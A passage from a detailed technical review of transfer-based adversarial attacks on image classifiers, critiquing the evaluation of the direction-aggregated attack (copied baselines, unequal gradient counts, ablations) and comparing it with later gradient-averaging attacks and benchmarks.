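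These calculations account only for variation from the choice of images. The noise and the resizing are also random, but the paper gives one success rate per attack and no spread over repeated runs. The experiment included only three defended networks, which is a small sample for generalising to others, however many images were used.

Later benchmarks have used more images. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) used 5,000 images that all its target models label correctly, which would reduce the standard error at 94% to about 0.34 points. It also halved the perturbation budget to 8. This weakens every attack, so success rates fall further below 100% and differences between attacks are easier to detect.

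### Copied baselines

Huang and colleagues took nearly all of the baseline results from Lin and colleagues' paper, saying that they had followed the same experimental settings. Copying the results avoids the risk of configuring a rival method badly when rerunning it, and Lin and colleagues had the most reason to make SI-NI-FGSM work well. But it also means that the two sides of these comparisons came from different code, run by different people.

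The copying introduced two errors. Lin and colleagues report that DIM examples built on Inception-ResNet-v2 fooled ResNet-101 on 57.4% of images, but the later paper gives 47.4%. It also gives 53.4% for an SI-NI-DIM result that they report as 52.4%. Neither error in these baselines changes which attack won. The MI-FGSM results do not appear in Lin and colleagues' tables, so Huang and colleagues presumably ran that attack themselves.

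They also reran two baselines against two defences that clean the image before classifying it. The success rates they obtained differed from those of Lin and colleagues by 0.5 to 1.7 points, and both results for SI-NI-TI-DIM were lower. They may have placed the defences in front of a different network, so the differences may not all be due to variation between runs. Still, rerunning a baseline can evidently change its success rate by as much as the direction-aggregated attack's entire lead with four surrogates.

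### Iterations and step size

The number of iterations did not match either. Huang and colleagues used 12 steps of about 1.33 grey levels. Lin and colleagues state that they used 16 iterations with a step size of 1.6, following Dong and colleagues, who in fact used 10 iterations. Their printed algorithm instead sets the step to $\epsilon/T$, which gives 1.0 for 16 iterations. The possible settings are therefore:

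| Reading of the baseline settings | Iterations | Step size | Sum of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated in the text | 16 | 1.6 | 25.6 |
| Step size from the algorithm | 16 | 1.0 | 16 |
| Following Dong and colleagues | 10 | 1.6 | 16 |
| Direction-aggregated attack | 12 | 1.33 | 16 |

None of the baseline readings matches the last row. On the first reading, the steps add up to more than the budget, which tends to produce larger perturbations and would favour the baselines.

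*Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) varied the number of iterations, the step size and the momentum of seven iterative attacks. It found that the best number of iterations and step size differ between attacks, and it calls these settings "overlooked confounders" in comparisons. *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, notes that ten iterations are customary when any wrong label counts as success. It recommends running attacks until the success rate levels off, which would give slow and fast attacks an equal chance.

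A mismatch of a few iterations is unlikely to explain gaps of 19 points, since MI-FGSM lost less than 13 points in Yang and colleagues' tests even when the number of iterations increased tenfold. But the mismatch is a serious alternative explanation for leads of one or two points on normally trained targets.

### Unequal gradient counts

The largest imbalance is in computation. The direction-aggregated attack computes about 30 gradients per iteration, while SI-NI-FGSM computes 5. Per image, this amounts to about 360 gradients for the direction-aggregated attack and 50 to 80 for SI-NI-FGSM, depending on how many iterations Lin and colleagues used. With four surrogates, each gradient involves four networks, so the direction-aggregated attack computes about 1,440 network gradients per image and SI-NI-FGSM computes 200 to 320.

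Niu varied the number of gradients per iteration in four other attacks that sample points around the image. Success rates rose substantially for all four up to about 15 gradients, and for three of them could rise further with more. An attack that uses 30 gradients should therefore beat a similar one that uses 5, even if it combines gradients no better.

SI-NI-FGSM could not have made use of more gradients just by adding copies, because a sixth copy, with pixel values divided by 32, would have almost no contrast. But SI-NI-DIM also resizes images at random, so it could have averaged 30 gradients by using six random resizings of each of its five copies. Running the direction-aggregated attack with five noisy copies would also equalise the number of gradients. Huang and colleagues tried different numbers of copies, but never fewer than ten.

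The amount of computation matters for the claim that combining directions is a better idea than scaling the image, but it hardly matters if the aim is only to show that defended networks are vulnerable. Wang and colleagues note that many recent attacks improve transfer by computing more gradients, and they ask researchers to report how much computation their attacks use.

The experiments also don't compare the attack with the most similar one, the variance-reduced attack of Wu and colleagues, so they don't measure the effect of taking the gradients' signs before summing.

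### A narrow range of networks

Six of the seven networks belong to the Inception family, and the seventh is a ResNet. All are convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small filters across it, and their designs date from 2016 and 2017. The experiment tests transfer between families when ResNet-101 is the surrogate, since all six targets are then Inception networks. DA-TI-DIM beat SI-NI-TI-DIM on all six, by 1.2 to 1.7 points on the normally trained targets and 10.0 to 19.8 points on the adversarially trained ones.

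The four-surrogate experiment is more limited because every target shares its design with a surrogate. The three targets are adversarially trained versions of Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2, and the attacker used ordinary versions of both as surrogates. The 94.6% therefore measures transfer to networks with new weights but not new designs. Sharing a design may not have helped much, since ResNet-101 was the best single surrogate for DA-TI-DIM against all three targets.

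Huang and colleagues tested no vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to each other. These networks were new when they posted their paper, and adversarial examples often transfer to them much less well. When Wang and colleagues built MI-FGSM examples on ResNet-50, the success rates were 37.4% to 57.9% on three other convolutional networks, but only 14.5% to 28.1% on four vision transformers. A success rate of 80% between two Inception networks is therefore a poor predictor of how well an attack will work on the more varied targets that researchers use now.

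## Which parts and settings produce the gain

DA-MI-FGSM adds momentum and the aggregation of attack directions to I-FGSM. Huang and colleagues report results for each addition alone and for both together, which allows a two-by-two comparison on every target.

### Aggregation and momentum together

In the table, "neither" is I-FGSM, "momentum only" is MI-FGSM, "aggregation only" is DA-I-FGSM and "both" is DA-MI-FGSM. The surrogate is Inception-v3, and all entries are success rates in percent or gains in percentage points.

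| Target | Neither | Momentum only | Aggregation only | Both | Sum of separate gains | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 20.7 | 40.0 | 44.0 | 80.6 | 42.6 | 59.9 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 18.5 | 38.2 | 39.2 | 78.5 | 40.4 | 60.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 15.3 | 32.3 | 34.3 | 72.2 | 36.0 | 56.9 |
| Inception-v3 (ens3) | 3.6 | 12.5 | 23.7 | 40.6 | 29.0 | 37.0 |
| Inception-v3 (ens4) | 5.8 | 12.8 | 22.4 | 40.4 | 23.6 | 34.6 |
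| Inception-ResNet-v2 (adversarially trained) | 2.9 | 6.8 | 12.4 | 26.5 | 13.4 | 23.6 |

On each of the six targets, the joint gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains. The excess is 17.3 points on Inception-v4, about six standard errors if the four runs are independent. On ens3 it is 8.0 points, a little over three standard errors.

Aggregation alone and momentum alone add about the same number of points on the normally trained targets. On the adversarially trained targets, aggregation alone adds more than twice as many points as momentum alone.

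Whether the two strengthen each other depends on whether the gain is measured in percentage points or in odds. On the three normally trained targets, the combination multiplies the odds of success by about twice the factor expected from the separate effects. On ens4 and the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2, it multiplies them by almost exactly the expected factor, and on ens3 by only 0.6 times that factor. When the starting success rate is as low as 3% to 6%, two effects that multiply the odds independently will together add more percentage points than the sum of their separate gains. So the evidence that each makes the other more effective comes from the normally trained targets.

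The four attacks were also not part of one controlled run. The I-FGSM results come from Lin and colleagues, who state a different number of iterations and a different step size. To see how much this matters, write the excess as

$$\text{excess} = S_{\text{both}} + S_{\text{neither}} - S_{\text{momentum}} - S_{\text{aggregation}},$$

where each $S$ is a success rate. I-FGSM would have to succeed on only 3.4% of images, instead of 20.7%, for the excess on Inception-v4 to disappear. The momentum result is less certain, since Wang and He measured 43.6% for the same pair of networks and Dong and colleagues 48.8%. Those figures would reduce the excess to 13.7 and 8.5 points.

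Wu and colleagues combined momentum with gradient averaging. From ResNet-18 to DenseNet-121, attacks succeeded on 65.6% of images with momentum alone, 73.1% with averaging alone, and 86.5% with both. I-FGSM, which uses neither, succeeded on 49.2% in a separate experiment in the same paper with the same step size and number of steps. Against that baseline, the joint gain is 37.3 points, slightly less than the 40.3-point sum of the separate gains. Across the six pairs of networks with all four results, the joint gain ranged from 3.6 points below the sum to 3.7 points above it. The two effects roughly multiplied when measured as changes in the odds of success.

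The inner sign could explain why Huang and colleagues found a larger combined effect, but the experiments differ in other ways too. Their attack takes 12 steps, so momentum accumulates over more steps than in the five-step attack of Wu and colleagues. Their steps also add up to exactly the budget, while those in the earlier study add up to more than the budget. A pixel value in the later study therefore reaches its limit only if all 12 steps move it in the same direction. Momentum makes the steps more consistent in direction, so it may have enlarged the perturbations more in the later study. Reporting the average perturbation size for all four attacks would show whether it did.

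### How the settings change the result

Huang and colleagues also varied the settings of DA-MI-FGSM one at a time, using each of the four normally trained networks as the surrogate. The trends were similar for all four.

| Setting | Range | Effect on normally trained targets | Effect on adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy copies, $N$ | 10 to 50 | Fast rise up to about 30, then flattening | Same |
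| Noise, $\sigma$ | 0 to 0.09 | Sharp rise, then flattening | Same |
| Budget, $\epsilon$ | 10 to 16 | Steady rise | Same |
| Iterations, $T$ | 5 to 22 | Fast rise up to about 10, then flat or slightly rising | Fast rise up to about 10, then a slight fall |
| Step size, $\alpha$ | 2 down to 1 | Flat or slightly falling as steps shrink | Rising as steps shrink |

Sampling theory predicts the flattening near $N = 30$. If random error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, 10 copies leave 32% of the error of a single gradient, 30 copies leave 18% and 50 copies leave 14%. Going from 10 to 30 copies therefore removes about three times as much error as going from 30 to 50. The default of 30 is a sensible compromise, although a user with little computing time could reasonably choose fewer.

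The setting $\sigma = 0$ serves as a control. All the copies are then identical, so the attack computes the same gradient 30 times and the signs always agree. This makes it equivalent to MI-FGSM with a running sum of signs in place of scaled gradients. Success rises sharply once the copies differ, even though the number of gradient computations and the inner sign are unchanged, so most of the gain must come from sampling different points. This comparison doesn't show whether the inner sign helps once noise is added.

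The largest noise tested equals 11.5 or 23 grey levels, depending on the pixel scale. Wu and colleagues found that success peaked at 15 to 20 grey levels and then fell, so if the correct figure is 11.5, the later tests stopped before a decline would be expected. The best amount of noise may also depend on the target. Niu varied the size of the neighbourhood that another attack samples from. Success on normally trained models peaked when the neighbourhood extended to twice the budget, while success on adversarially trained models kept rising. Beyond 3.5 times the budget, transfer declined.

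If samples are uniform between plus and minus twice a budget of 16, their standard deviation is about 18 grey levels. That is well above the default noise level of the direction-aggregated attack, on either reading of that default. Stronger noise might therefore help against adversarially trained targets, though the two attacks choose their sample points differently.

The experiment on iterations mixes the effect of more iterations with that of larger perturbations. Huang and colleagues fixed the step size at 1.6, so five iterations can change a pixel value by at most 8 grey levels, and it takes ten to reach the budget of 16. Part of the rise in success rate up to $T = 10$ must therefore come from larger perturbations. Beyond $T = 10$ the limit stays at 16, and the slight fall in success rate on adversarially trained targets looks more like overfitting to the surrogate. Huang and colleagues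 suggest that normally trained targets don't show this fall because their decision boundaries are closer to the surrogate's.

Smaller steps generally produce smaller perturbations, yet they increase success on adversarially trained targets, so a larger perturbation can't explain that gain. The attack took 16 iterations in this test. With a step of 2, a pixel value can reach its limit after eight steps in the same direction, while with a step of 1 it needs all 16. One possible explanation for the gain is that small steps leave pixels with inconsistent directions closer to their original values, so the size of each pixel's change partly reflects how consistently the attack pushed it.

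Huang and colleagues argue that the images that still fail to fool the normally trained targets are unusually hard to attack. Adversarially trained networks also label about 90% or more of these images correctly, whereas ens3 correctly labels 59% of all the DA-MI-FGSM images built on Inception-v3, so the remaining images do seem to be hard. This can explain why smaller steps don't improve the attack on normally trained targets, but not why they sometimes weaken it slightly.

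The smallest perturbation budget tested is 10, which was reasonable in 2021. Zheng and colleagues report that recent studies have moved to budgets of 8 and even 4, because strong attacks now succeed relatively easily at 16. Testing these smaller budgets would show how much aggregation still helps at them.

Replacing the Gaussian noise with uniform noise of similar spread gave the same performance. Huang and colleagues conclude that the type of perturbation is not a key factor, but both kinds of noise add an independent random number to each pixel value. A weighted sum of many independent uniform numbers is close to Gaussian, so anything the network computes from a large patch of pixels will vary in almost the same way under either kind. Noise that shifts whole patches together would be a stronger test of their conclusion.

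### Is the gain only extra computation?

Wu and colleagues compared I-FGSM with a variance-reduced attack, giving each 100 gradients per image. I-FGSM used them for extra steps, while the variance-reduced attack used them to average over noisy copies of the image. When adversarial examples made on DenseNet-121 were tested on ResNet-152, I-FGSM succeeded on 50.1% of images and the variance-reduced attack on 80.6%. The variance-reduced attack had a higher success rate on all 20 pairs of networks. The difference was 19 to 33 percentage points except between the two VGG networks, where I-FGSM already succeeded on more than 90% of images.

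Their earlier I-FGSM experiment, with only five gradients per image, provides a third point for two of these pairs:

| Surrogate and target | I-FGSM, 5 gradients | I-FGSM, 100 gradients | Variance-reduced, 100 gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 to VGG-13 | 58.7% | 62.2% | 82.2% |
| VGG-13 to DenseNet-121 | 15.9% | 24.1% | 49.2% |

Computing twenty times as many gradients raised I-FGSM's success rate by 3.5 and 8.2 points. Computing the same number on noisy copies of the image raised it by a further 20.0 and 25.1 points. The two experiments may have used different images, but the gaps are too large for that to matter much.

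The advantage also held when Wu and colleagues attacked several networks at once with 200 gradients per network. Because ordinary success rates were close to 100%, they counted an attack as successful only if the correct label fell out of the target's top five predictions. With three ResNets as surrogates and DenseNet-121 as the target, the rate rose from 43.0% to 75.5%. This stricter criterion would have been useful in Huang and colleagues' four-surrogate experiment, where both leading attacks had success rates near 100%.

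Liu and Wang (2025), in *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability*, average gradients over copies in which the perturbation is shifted by a few pixels, without adding noise. Their method uses 30 copies in each of ten iterations. When they ran MI-FGSM for 300 iterations to match that number of gradients, its success rate on Inception-v3 fell from 34.5% to 30.4%. Here too, computing more gradients with momentum alone evidently doesn't improve transfer.

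Averaging more gradients doesn't help every surrogate. In Wu and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, averaging 100 gradients on a small ResNet raised a one-step attack's success rate against a DenseNet from 71.6% to 90.0%. With LeNet, an early and much less accurate network, as the surrogate, the rate against the same DenseNet rose only from 28.7% to 29.0%. Averaging can remove local noise from LeNet's gradients, but it can't add features that LeNet never learned.

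With the number of gradients held equal, gradients from scattered points are more useful than gradients from additional steps, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. But the comparison tests no other use of the extra gradients, so it doesn't show that random noise is the best way to scatter the points. Liu and Wang's shifted copies also improve transfer. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, these copies raised MI-FGSM's success rate on DenseNet-121 from 50.6% to 62.6%.

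Averaging more gradients can also make the attack much slower. In a version that used every possible shift, computing 25 gradients per iteration took 1.92 seconds per image, compared with 0.07 seconds for one gradient. That is about 27 times as long, so processing the copies together doesn't always save time.

### Does taking the signs first matter?

The equal-compute experiment of Wu and colleagues averages raw gradients, so it supports sampling around the image but does not test the inner sign. Huang and colleagues report no experiment without the inner sign, and no published test seems to change only the inner sign, with the noisy copies, steps and gradient count fixed.

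The nearest evidence in favour of signs comes from attacks on several networks at once. Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, compared two ways of choosing a direction from the losses $L_1, \dots, L_K$ of $K$ networks:

$$d_{\text{signs}} = \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{K}\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L_i)\right), \qquad d_{\text{raw}} = \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{K}\nabla_x L_i\right).$$

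The direction-aggregated attack's rule can also be applied to several networks instead of noisy copies, by averaging the directions of the networks' gradients. This achieved up to 1.56 times the success rate of averaging the raw gradients, with the same amount of computation. The proposed explanation is "gradient domination", in which one network has much larger gradients than the others and almost alone determines the direction of the raw average. For one CIFAR-10 image, the raw average had almost the same signs as the gradient of one of the three networks.

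A network with unusually large gradients can dominate throughout an attack, but a noisy copy of an image cannot dominate for long, because the direction-aggregated attack draws new copies in every iteration. The differences in weight between copies also shrink as the attack succeeds. Early on, one copy can have fifty times the weight of another in the raw average. Once the true label's probabilities for the two copies have fallen to 0.05 and 0.01, their weights are 0.95 and 0.99. If the inner sign helps by preventing domination, it should therefore help mainly in the first few iterations.

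Ravikumar and colleagues also measured success differently. They counted how often the attack fooled the same group of networks that supplied the gradients, so they did not test transfer to an unseen model. The group chose its label by majority vote, which favours an attack that gives each network equal influence, because thoroughly fooling one network out of three achieves nothing if the other two still agree on the correct label. The advantage was largest at small budgets. The main comparison used a budget of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.6 grey levels, and other attacks did nearly as well at around 0.03, about half the usual budget in transfer studies.

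Other evidence favours raw gradients. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, studied universal perturbations, where a single pattern has to fool a network on many different images. They illustrate the cost of taking signs early with two gradients:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
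| First gradient | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Second gradient | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Sum of gradients | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Sum of signs | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The sum of signs is zero at the two pixels with the strongest gradients, because a tiny gradient of the opposite sign cancels each strong one.

They then compared two versions of their attack with the same number of gradient computations. Both took a series of small signed steps on different batches of images. One kept the resulting perturbation, while the other returned to its starting point, added up the raw gradients from those steps and used the sum to take a single signed step. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the second version had a clearly higher average success rate over five networks.

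This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the inner sign either. Keeping all the small steps can move the perturbation much further than one step does, so the versions differ in the distance moved as well as in what they add up. The gradients also come from different photographs, so they probably differ more than gradients from noisy copies of one photograph. And Liu and colleagues capped the loss of each image so that no single image could dominate, which removes one problem that taking signs might solve.

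*Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2023) criticises the sign function in general because it reduces almost every gradient entry to plus or minus one, which distorts the direction of the update. The paper proposes rescaling the gradient instead. Its criticism also applies to the outer sign used in both direction aggregation and gradient averaging, so it doesn't favour either method.

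A direct test would compare three versions of DA-MI-FGSM with the same settings, where one sums signs, one sums raw gradients, and one divides each copy's gradient by its $L_1$ norm before summing. The third version gives every copy the same total weight but preserves the differences between pixels. If it did as well as the signs and both beat the raw gradients, the benefit would come from balancing the copies. If only the signs beat the raw gradients, the benefit would come from ignoring how large the gradient is at each pixel. With 5,000 images and success rates near 80%, a difference of two points would be about 2.5 standard errors, even if the analysis ignored that all versions attack the same images.

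## Comparisons with other averaging attacks on common benchmarks

Huang and colleagues compared direction aggregation with attacks from 2019 and earlier. Many later attacks also combine gradients from several points around the image. They differ in where they place the points and what they do to each gradient before averaging. Several groups have since run many of these attacks under shared settings, which gives a better idea of how much the differences matter.

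### Variance tuning

VMI-FGSM, which Wang and He published in the same year as the direction-aggregated attack, adds a correction to MI-FGSM. Let $A(x)$ be the average of the raw gradients at $N$ random points around an image:

$$A(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x L(x + r_i, y).$$

Each entry of $r_i$ is uniform between $-\beta\epsilon$ and $\beta\epsilon$. The correction is the difference between this average and the gradient at the image itself:

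$$V(x) = A(x) - \nabla_x L(x, y).$$

Wang and He call $V$ the gradient variance, although it is a vector with one entry per pixel value and has little to do with variance in the statistical sense. Each iteration adds the correction from the previous image to the gradient at the current one:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t^*, y) + V(x_{t-1}^*)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t^*, y) + V(x_{t-1}^*)\|_1}.$$

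The correction is zero in the first iteration because there is no previous image. The defaults are $N = 20$ and $\beta = 1.5$. With a budget of 16, the random points differ from the image by up to 24 grey levels per pixel value. These differences have a standard deviation of about 13.9, close to the 15 that Wu and colleagues used. Each iteration computes 21 gradients, so ten iterations compute 210.

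Written out over several iterations, variance tuning turns out to be close to ordinary gradient averaging. With $\mu = 1$ and without the normalisation, the running sum is

$$g_{t+1} = \nabla_x L(x_t^*, y) + \sum_{s=0}^{t-1} A(x_s^*).$$

The gradients at the earlier images cancel because each enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This leaves the neighbourhood averages from all earlier iterations and a single unaveraged gradient at the current image. In the actual attack, the cancellation is only approximate because the normalisation scales each iteration differently. Wang and colleagues summarise the rule for their benchmark with $V$ in the correction taken at the current image. The gradient at the current image then cancels immediately, and the attack is exactly gradient averaging with momentum.

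Wang and He varied the neighbourhood size and the number of sampled points, $N$, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. Even sampling within 3.2 grey levels of the image clearly improved transfer. Success on normally trained targets peaked at the default neighbourhood size. Transfer improved greatly as $N$ increased to 20 and only slowly after that, which resembles the flattening near 30 copies in the direction-aggregated attack.

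The two 2021 papers used the same networks, which allows a rough comparison. The surrogate is Inception-v3, and the success rates are in percent.

| Attack | Gradients per image | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM (run by Wang and He) | 10 | 43.6 | 42.4 | 35.7 |
| VMI-FGSM | 210 | 71.7 | 68.1 | 60.2 |
| VNI-FGSM (adds Nesterov momentum) | about 210 | 76.5 | 74.9 | 66.0 |
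| DA-MI-FGSM | 360 | 80.6 | 78.5 | 72.2 |

DA-MI-FGSM is 8.9 to 12.0 points ahead of VMI-FGSM. Easier images probably don't explain the gap, because Huang and colleagues report a slightly lower rate for MI-FGSM on Inception-v4 than Wang and He do. The gap could come from the inner sign, but also from the larger number of gradients, the two extra steps, the narrower noise or the unaveraged gradient that VMI-FGSM retains. Nesterov momentum alone closes about half of it.

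The order reverses when both attacks also transform the image. VNI-FGSM combined with DIM, TIM and the scaled copies from SI-NI-FGSM averaged 88.5% on these three targets, compared with 84.6% for DA-TI-DIM. Computation may explain this difference too. The combined attack uses more than 1,000 gradients per image if each of its gradients is an average over five scaled copies.

### Where other attacks take their gradients

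The later attacks keep the momentum loop and change what happens inside each iteration.

| Attack | What it combines | Where it takes the gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EMI-FGSM | Raw gradients | At points along the previous average gradient |
| SMI-FGRM | Rescaled gradients | At random points, each reached from the one before |
| GRA | Raw gradients, used to correct the gradient at the image | At random points around the image |
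| PGN | Pairs of gradients that together penalise steep slopes | At random points and a short step away from each |
| MEF | Raw gradients | At nearby points where the surrogate's loss is low |
| GAA | Gradients of an objective with three parts | At points around the image |

EMI-FGSM (enhanced momentum) uses no random noise. It averages gradients at points on a line through the current image:

$$\bar{g}_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_x L(x_t^* + c_i \cdot \bar{g}_{t-1}, y).$$

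EMI-FGSM averages gradients at several points along a line, with evenly spaced coefficients $c_i$. The line follows the average gradient from the previous iteration. NI-FGSM, the Nesterov attack, uses only one look-ahead point. EMI-FGSM's averaging smooths fluctuations in the loss along the line but not in other directions.

SMI-FGRM is the sampling-based rescaling method whose designers object to the sign function. It is of particular interest here because, as Wang and colleagues write the rule, it changes each gradient before averaging, as direction aggregation does. Each entry keeps its sign but gets a weight of

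$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

up to a constant factor, where $z$ is the logarithm of the entry's size, standardised over the whole image. An entry one standard deviation above the mean gets a weight of 0.73, and an entry one standard deviation below gets 0.27. Pixels with large gradients therefore still count for more, but the ratio is modest. Multiplying all of a copy's gradient entries by the same number adds a constant to the logarithms, and the standardisation removes it again. A noisy copy with unusually large gradients overall thus has no extra influence. In this respect the rule behaves like the inner sign, while it preserves some of the differences between pixels that the inner sign discards.

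GRA (gradient relevance attack) corrects the gradient at the image using the average gradient at random neighbours. It also tracks each pixel's sign between iterations and penalises pixels whose sign keeps flipping.

PGN, the gradient-norm penalty introduced earlier, maximises the loss minus a penalty for steepness, $L - \lambda\|\nabla L\|_2$. The gradient of the penalty is $\lambda H u$, where $H$ is the Hessian and $u$ is the loss gradient scaled to length 1. Computing $H$ for a whole image is impractical, but the difference between two gradients a short distance $h$ apart approximates $Hu$. This gives

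$$\nabla\left(L - \lambda\|\nabla L\|_2\right) \approx \left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{h}\right)\nabla L(x) + \frac{\lambda}{h}\,\nabla L(x - hu).$$

For $\lambda$ smaller than $h$, the penalised gradient is a weighted average of two ordinary gradients, one at the point itself and one after a small step that lowers the loss. PGN does this at many random points, computing two gradients per point. Niu notes that PGN and GRA both build on plain random sampling, which averages raw gradients at uniformly distributed points and uses the average to update the momentum.

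*Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* introduces MEF, which aims to raise the worst-case (lowest) loss near the adversarial example. It starts from random neighbours, moves towards points where the surrogate's loss is low, and uses the gradients there to raise the loss. It saves computation by reusing gradients from the main loop to find these points. GAA (gradient aggregation attack) combines the ordinary loss with a worst-case loss and a term for the gap between the two.

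Other attacks average gradients over transformed images or over several networks. OPS applies various transformations and random perturbations to copies of the image. SVRE attacks several surrogate models and uses the differences between their gradients to steady the average.

### The 2026 benchmark

Xiaosen Wang, who also devised VMI-FGSM, and colleagues ran 27 gradient-based attacks. They generated all the examples on ResNet-50 from the same 1,000 images, with a perturbation budget of 16, ten iterations and a step size of 1.6. They tested the examples on four convolutional networks (ResNet-50 itself, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four vision transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin), all normally trained, and on five defended models.

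In the table below, the first column gives the average over the three convolutional networks other than ResNet-50, and the second gives the average over the four transformers. The third is the published average over all 13 models, and the last is that average without ResNet-50.

| Attack | Convolutional targets, % | Vision transformers, % | All 13 models, % | Without the surrogate, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
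| I-FGSM | 29.3 | 12.3 | 27.7 | 21.7 |
| FGSM | 45.2 | 16.0 | 30.3 | 28.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 49.6 | 22.8 | 38.3 | 33.1 |
| VMI-FGSM | 65.0 | 46.7 | 52.7 | 48.8 |
| SMI-FGRM | 71.9 | 41.9 | 53.9 | 50.1 |
| EMI-FGSM | 76.9 | 44.4 | 54.7 | 50.9 |
| GAA | 83.0 | 60.1 | 66.6 | 64.2 |
| GRA | 83.3 | 63.0 | 67.9 | 65.4 |
| PGN | 86.8 | 67.3 | 70.6 | 68.2 |
| MEF | 93.6 | 81.6 | 77.5 | 75.7 |
| OPS (transforms the image) | 98.7 | 94.8 | 91.2 | 90.4 |

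Every attack does worse on transformers than on convolutional networks. The drop is smaller for the best attacks, at 12 percentage points for MEF compared with 27 for MI-FGSM, partly because rates near 100% leave little room to differ. The odds of success fall by a factor of 3.2 to 3.3 for MI-FGSM, PGN and MEF alike, so averaging has raised success on both families without narrowing the gap in odds between them.

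VMI-FGSM is an exception, with a factor of only 2.1. EMI-FGSM beats it by 12 points on the convolutional targets but is slightly behind on the transformers. This may be because averaging over points scattered in all directions removes more of what is specific to ResNet-50 than averaging over points on a single line. But SMI-FGRM, which samples at random, shows a similar pattern, so this explanation is far from certain.

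The results for PGN suggest that sampling matters more than the penalty. GNP, another attack in the benchmark, also penalises the size of the gradient, but only at the image itself. It averaged 43.6%, about 5 points more than MI-FGSM, whereas PGN averaged 32 points more than MI-FGSM. The benchmark did not test PGN's random sampling without its penalty, so it does not show how much each contributed to the rest of the gain.

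In these results, VMI-FGSM still does fairly well against newer attacks. Ten of the 21 attacks listed after it have a lower average. Wang and colleagues infer from this that researchers have often left strong baselines out of their comparisons. That is probably right, but some of the ten, such as AI-FGTM and I-FGS²M, compute one gradient per iteration, while VMI-FGSM computes 21, so their lower averages don't show that their changes to the update are useless.

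Small differences in the table may be due to the choice of images. Each image's score is the share of the 13 models that it fools, which lies between 0 and 1, so the standard deviation of the scores can't exceed 0.5. With 1,000 images, the standard error of an attack's average is at most 1.6 points. VMI-FGSM, SMI-FGRM and EMI-FGSM are within 2 points of each other, so their order could easily change with another set of images. PGN and MEF are clearly ahead of them.

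The benchmark doesn't rank the direction-aggregated attack, which isn't among the 27. (The attack listed as DTA is the direction-tuning attack of Yang and colleagues.) It wouldn't be safe to insert the numbers from Huang and colleagues, because the benchmark's results can differ widely from published ones. For direction tuning from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, for example, the benchmark gives 64.2%, while Yang and colleagues reported 90.0%. Different settings could explain such a gap, as could different pretrained weights, since ResNet-50 has several versions. Wang and colleagues recommend the newer weights, which were trained with stronger data augmentation.

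I would guess that DA-MI-FGSM would do better than VMI-FGSM in this benchmark, because it led on Inception networks. It is much harder to say whether it would come close to PGN or MEF, because Huang and colleagues tested no transformers.

### What the benchmark averages leave out

The published average includes success on ResNet-50, the surrogate model, where the attacker has the gradients and nearly every iterative attack succeeds. Including it raises the averages of the weakest attacks most. Without ResNet-50, I-FGSM's average falls from 27.7% to 21.7%, while MEF's falls only from 77.5% to 75.7%. FGSM's lead over I-FGSM, much of which the published average hides, grows from 2.6 to 7.0 percentage points. The order of the attacks in the table stays the same.

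The problem is worse in the separate comparison of attacks that use several surrogates, where four of the 13 columns are networks that supplied gradients. Across all 13 columns, SVRE has a mean of 66.2%, and a plain average over the four networks has a mean of 66.8%. On the nine other models, the means fall to 51.4% and 52.2%. SVRE's more elaborate averaging showed no benefit in this test.

As in the original experiments, unequal gradient counts are a more serious problem, because the tables don't list how much computation each attack uses. The tables show which attack is strongest at its chosen settings, which is useful for testing a defence, but they don't show how much of its lead comes from its sampling method.

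OPS's 91.2% is far above MEF's 77.5%, but Wang and colleagues warn against directly comparing attacks from different categories, because an attacker can combine them. OPS draws on two categories, transformations and random perturbations, so it would be fairer to compare it with MEF combined with image transformations.

The comparison also depends on the fixed number of iterations. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that momentum attacks level off by about the tenth iteration, while other kinds of attack may still be improving. They recommend plotting success against the number of iterations.

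Finally, the drop on transformers depends on having a convolutional surrogate. The benchmark TA-Bench, from *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, used each of ten networks as the surrogate in turn. It reports the targets' accuracy on the adversarial images, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks. With one of the stronger attacks and a budget of 8, four transformers had accuracies of 37% to 48% on examples built on ResNet-50, while five convolutional networks had accuracies of 28% to 37% on examples built on the transformer ViT-B. Examples transferred better from the transformer to the convolutional networks than the other way around, and ViT-B was also the better surrogate on average.

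### Comparisons with equal numbers of gradients

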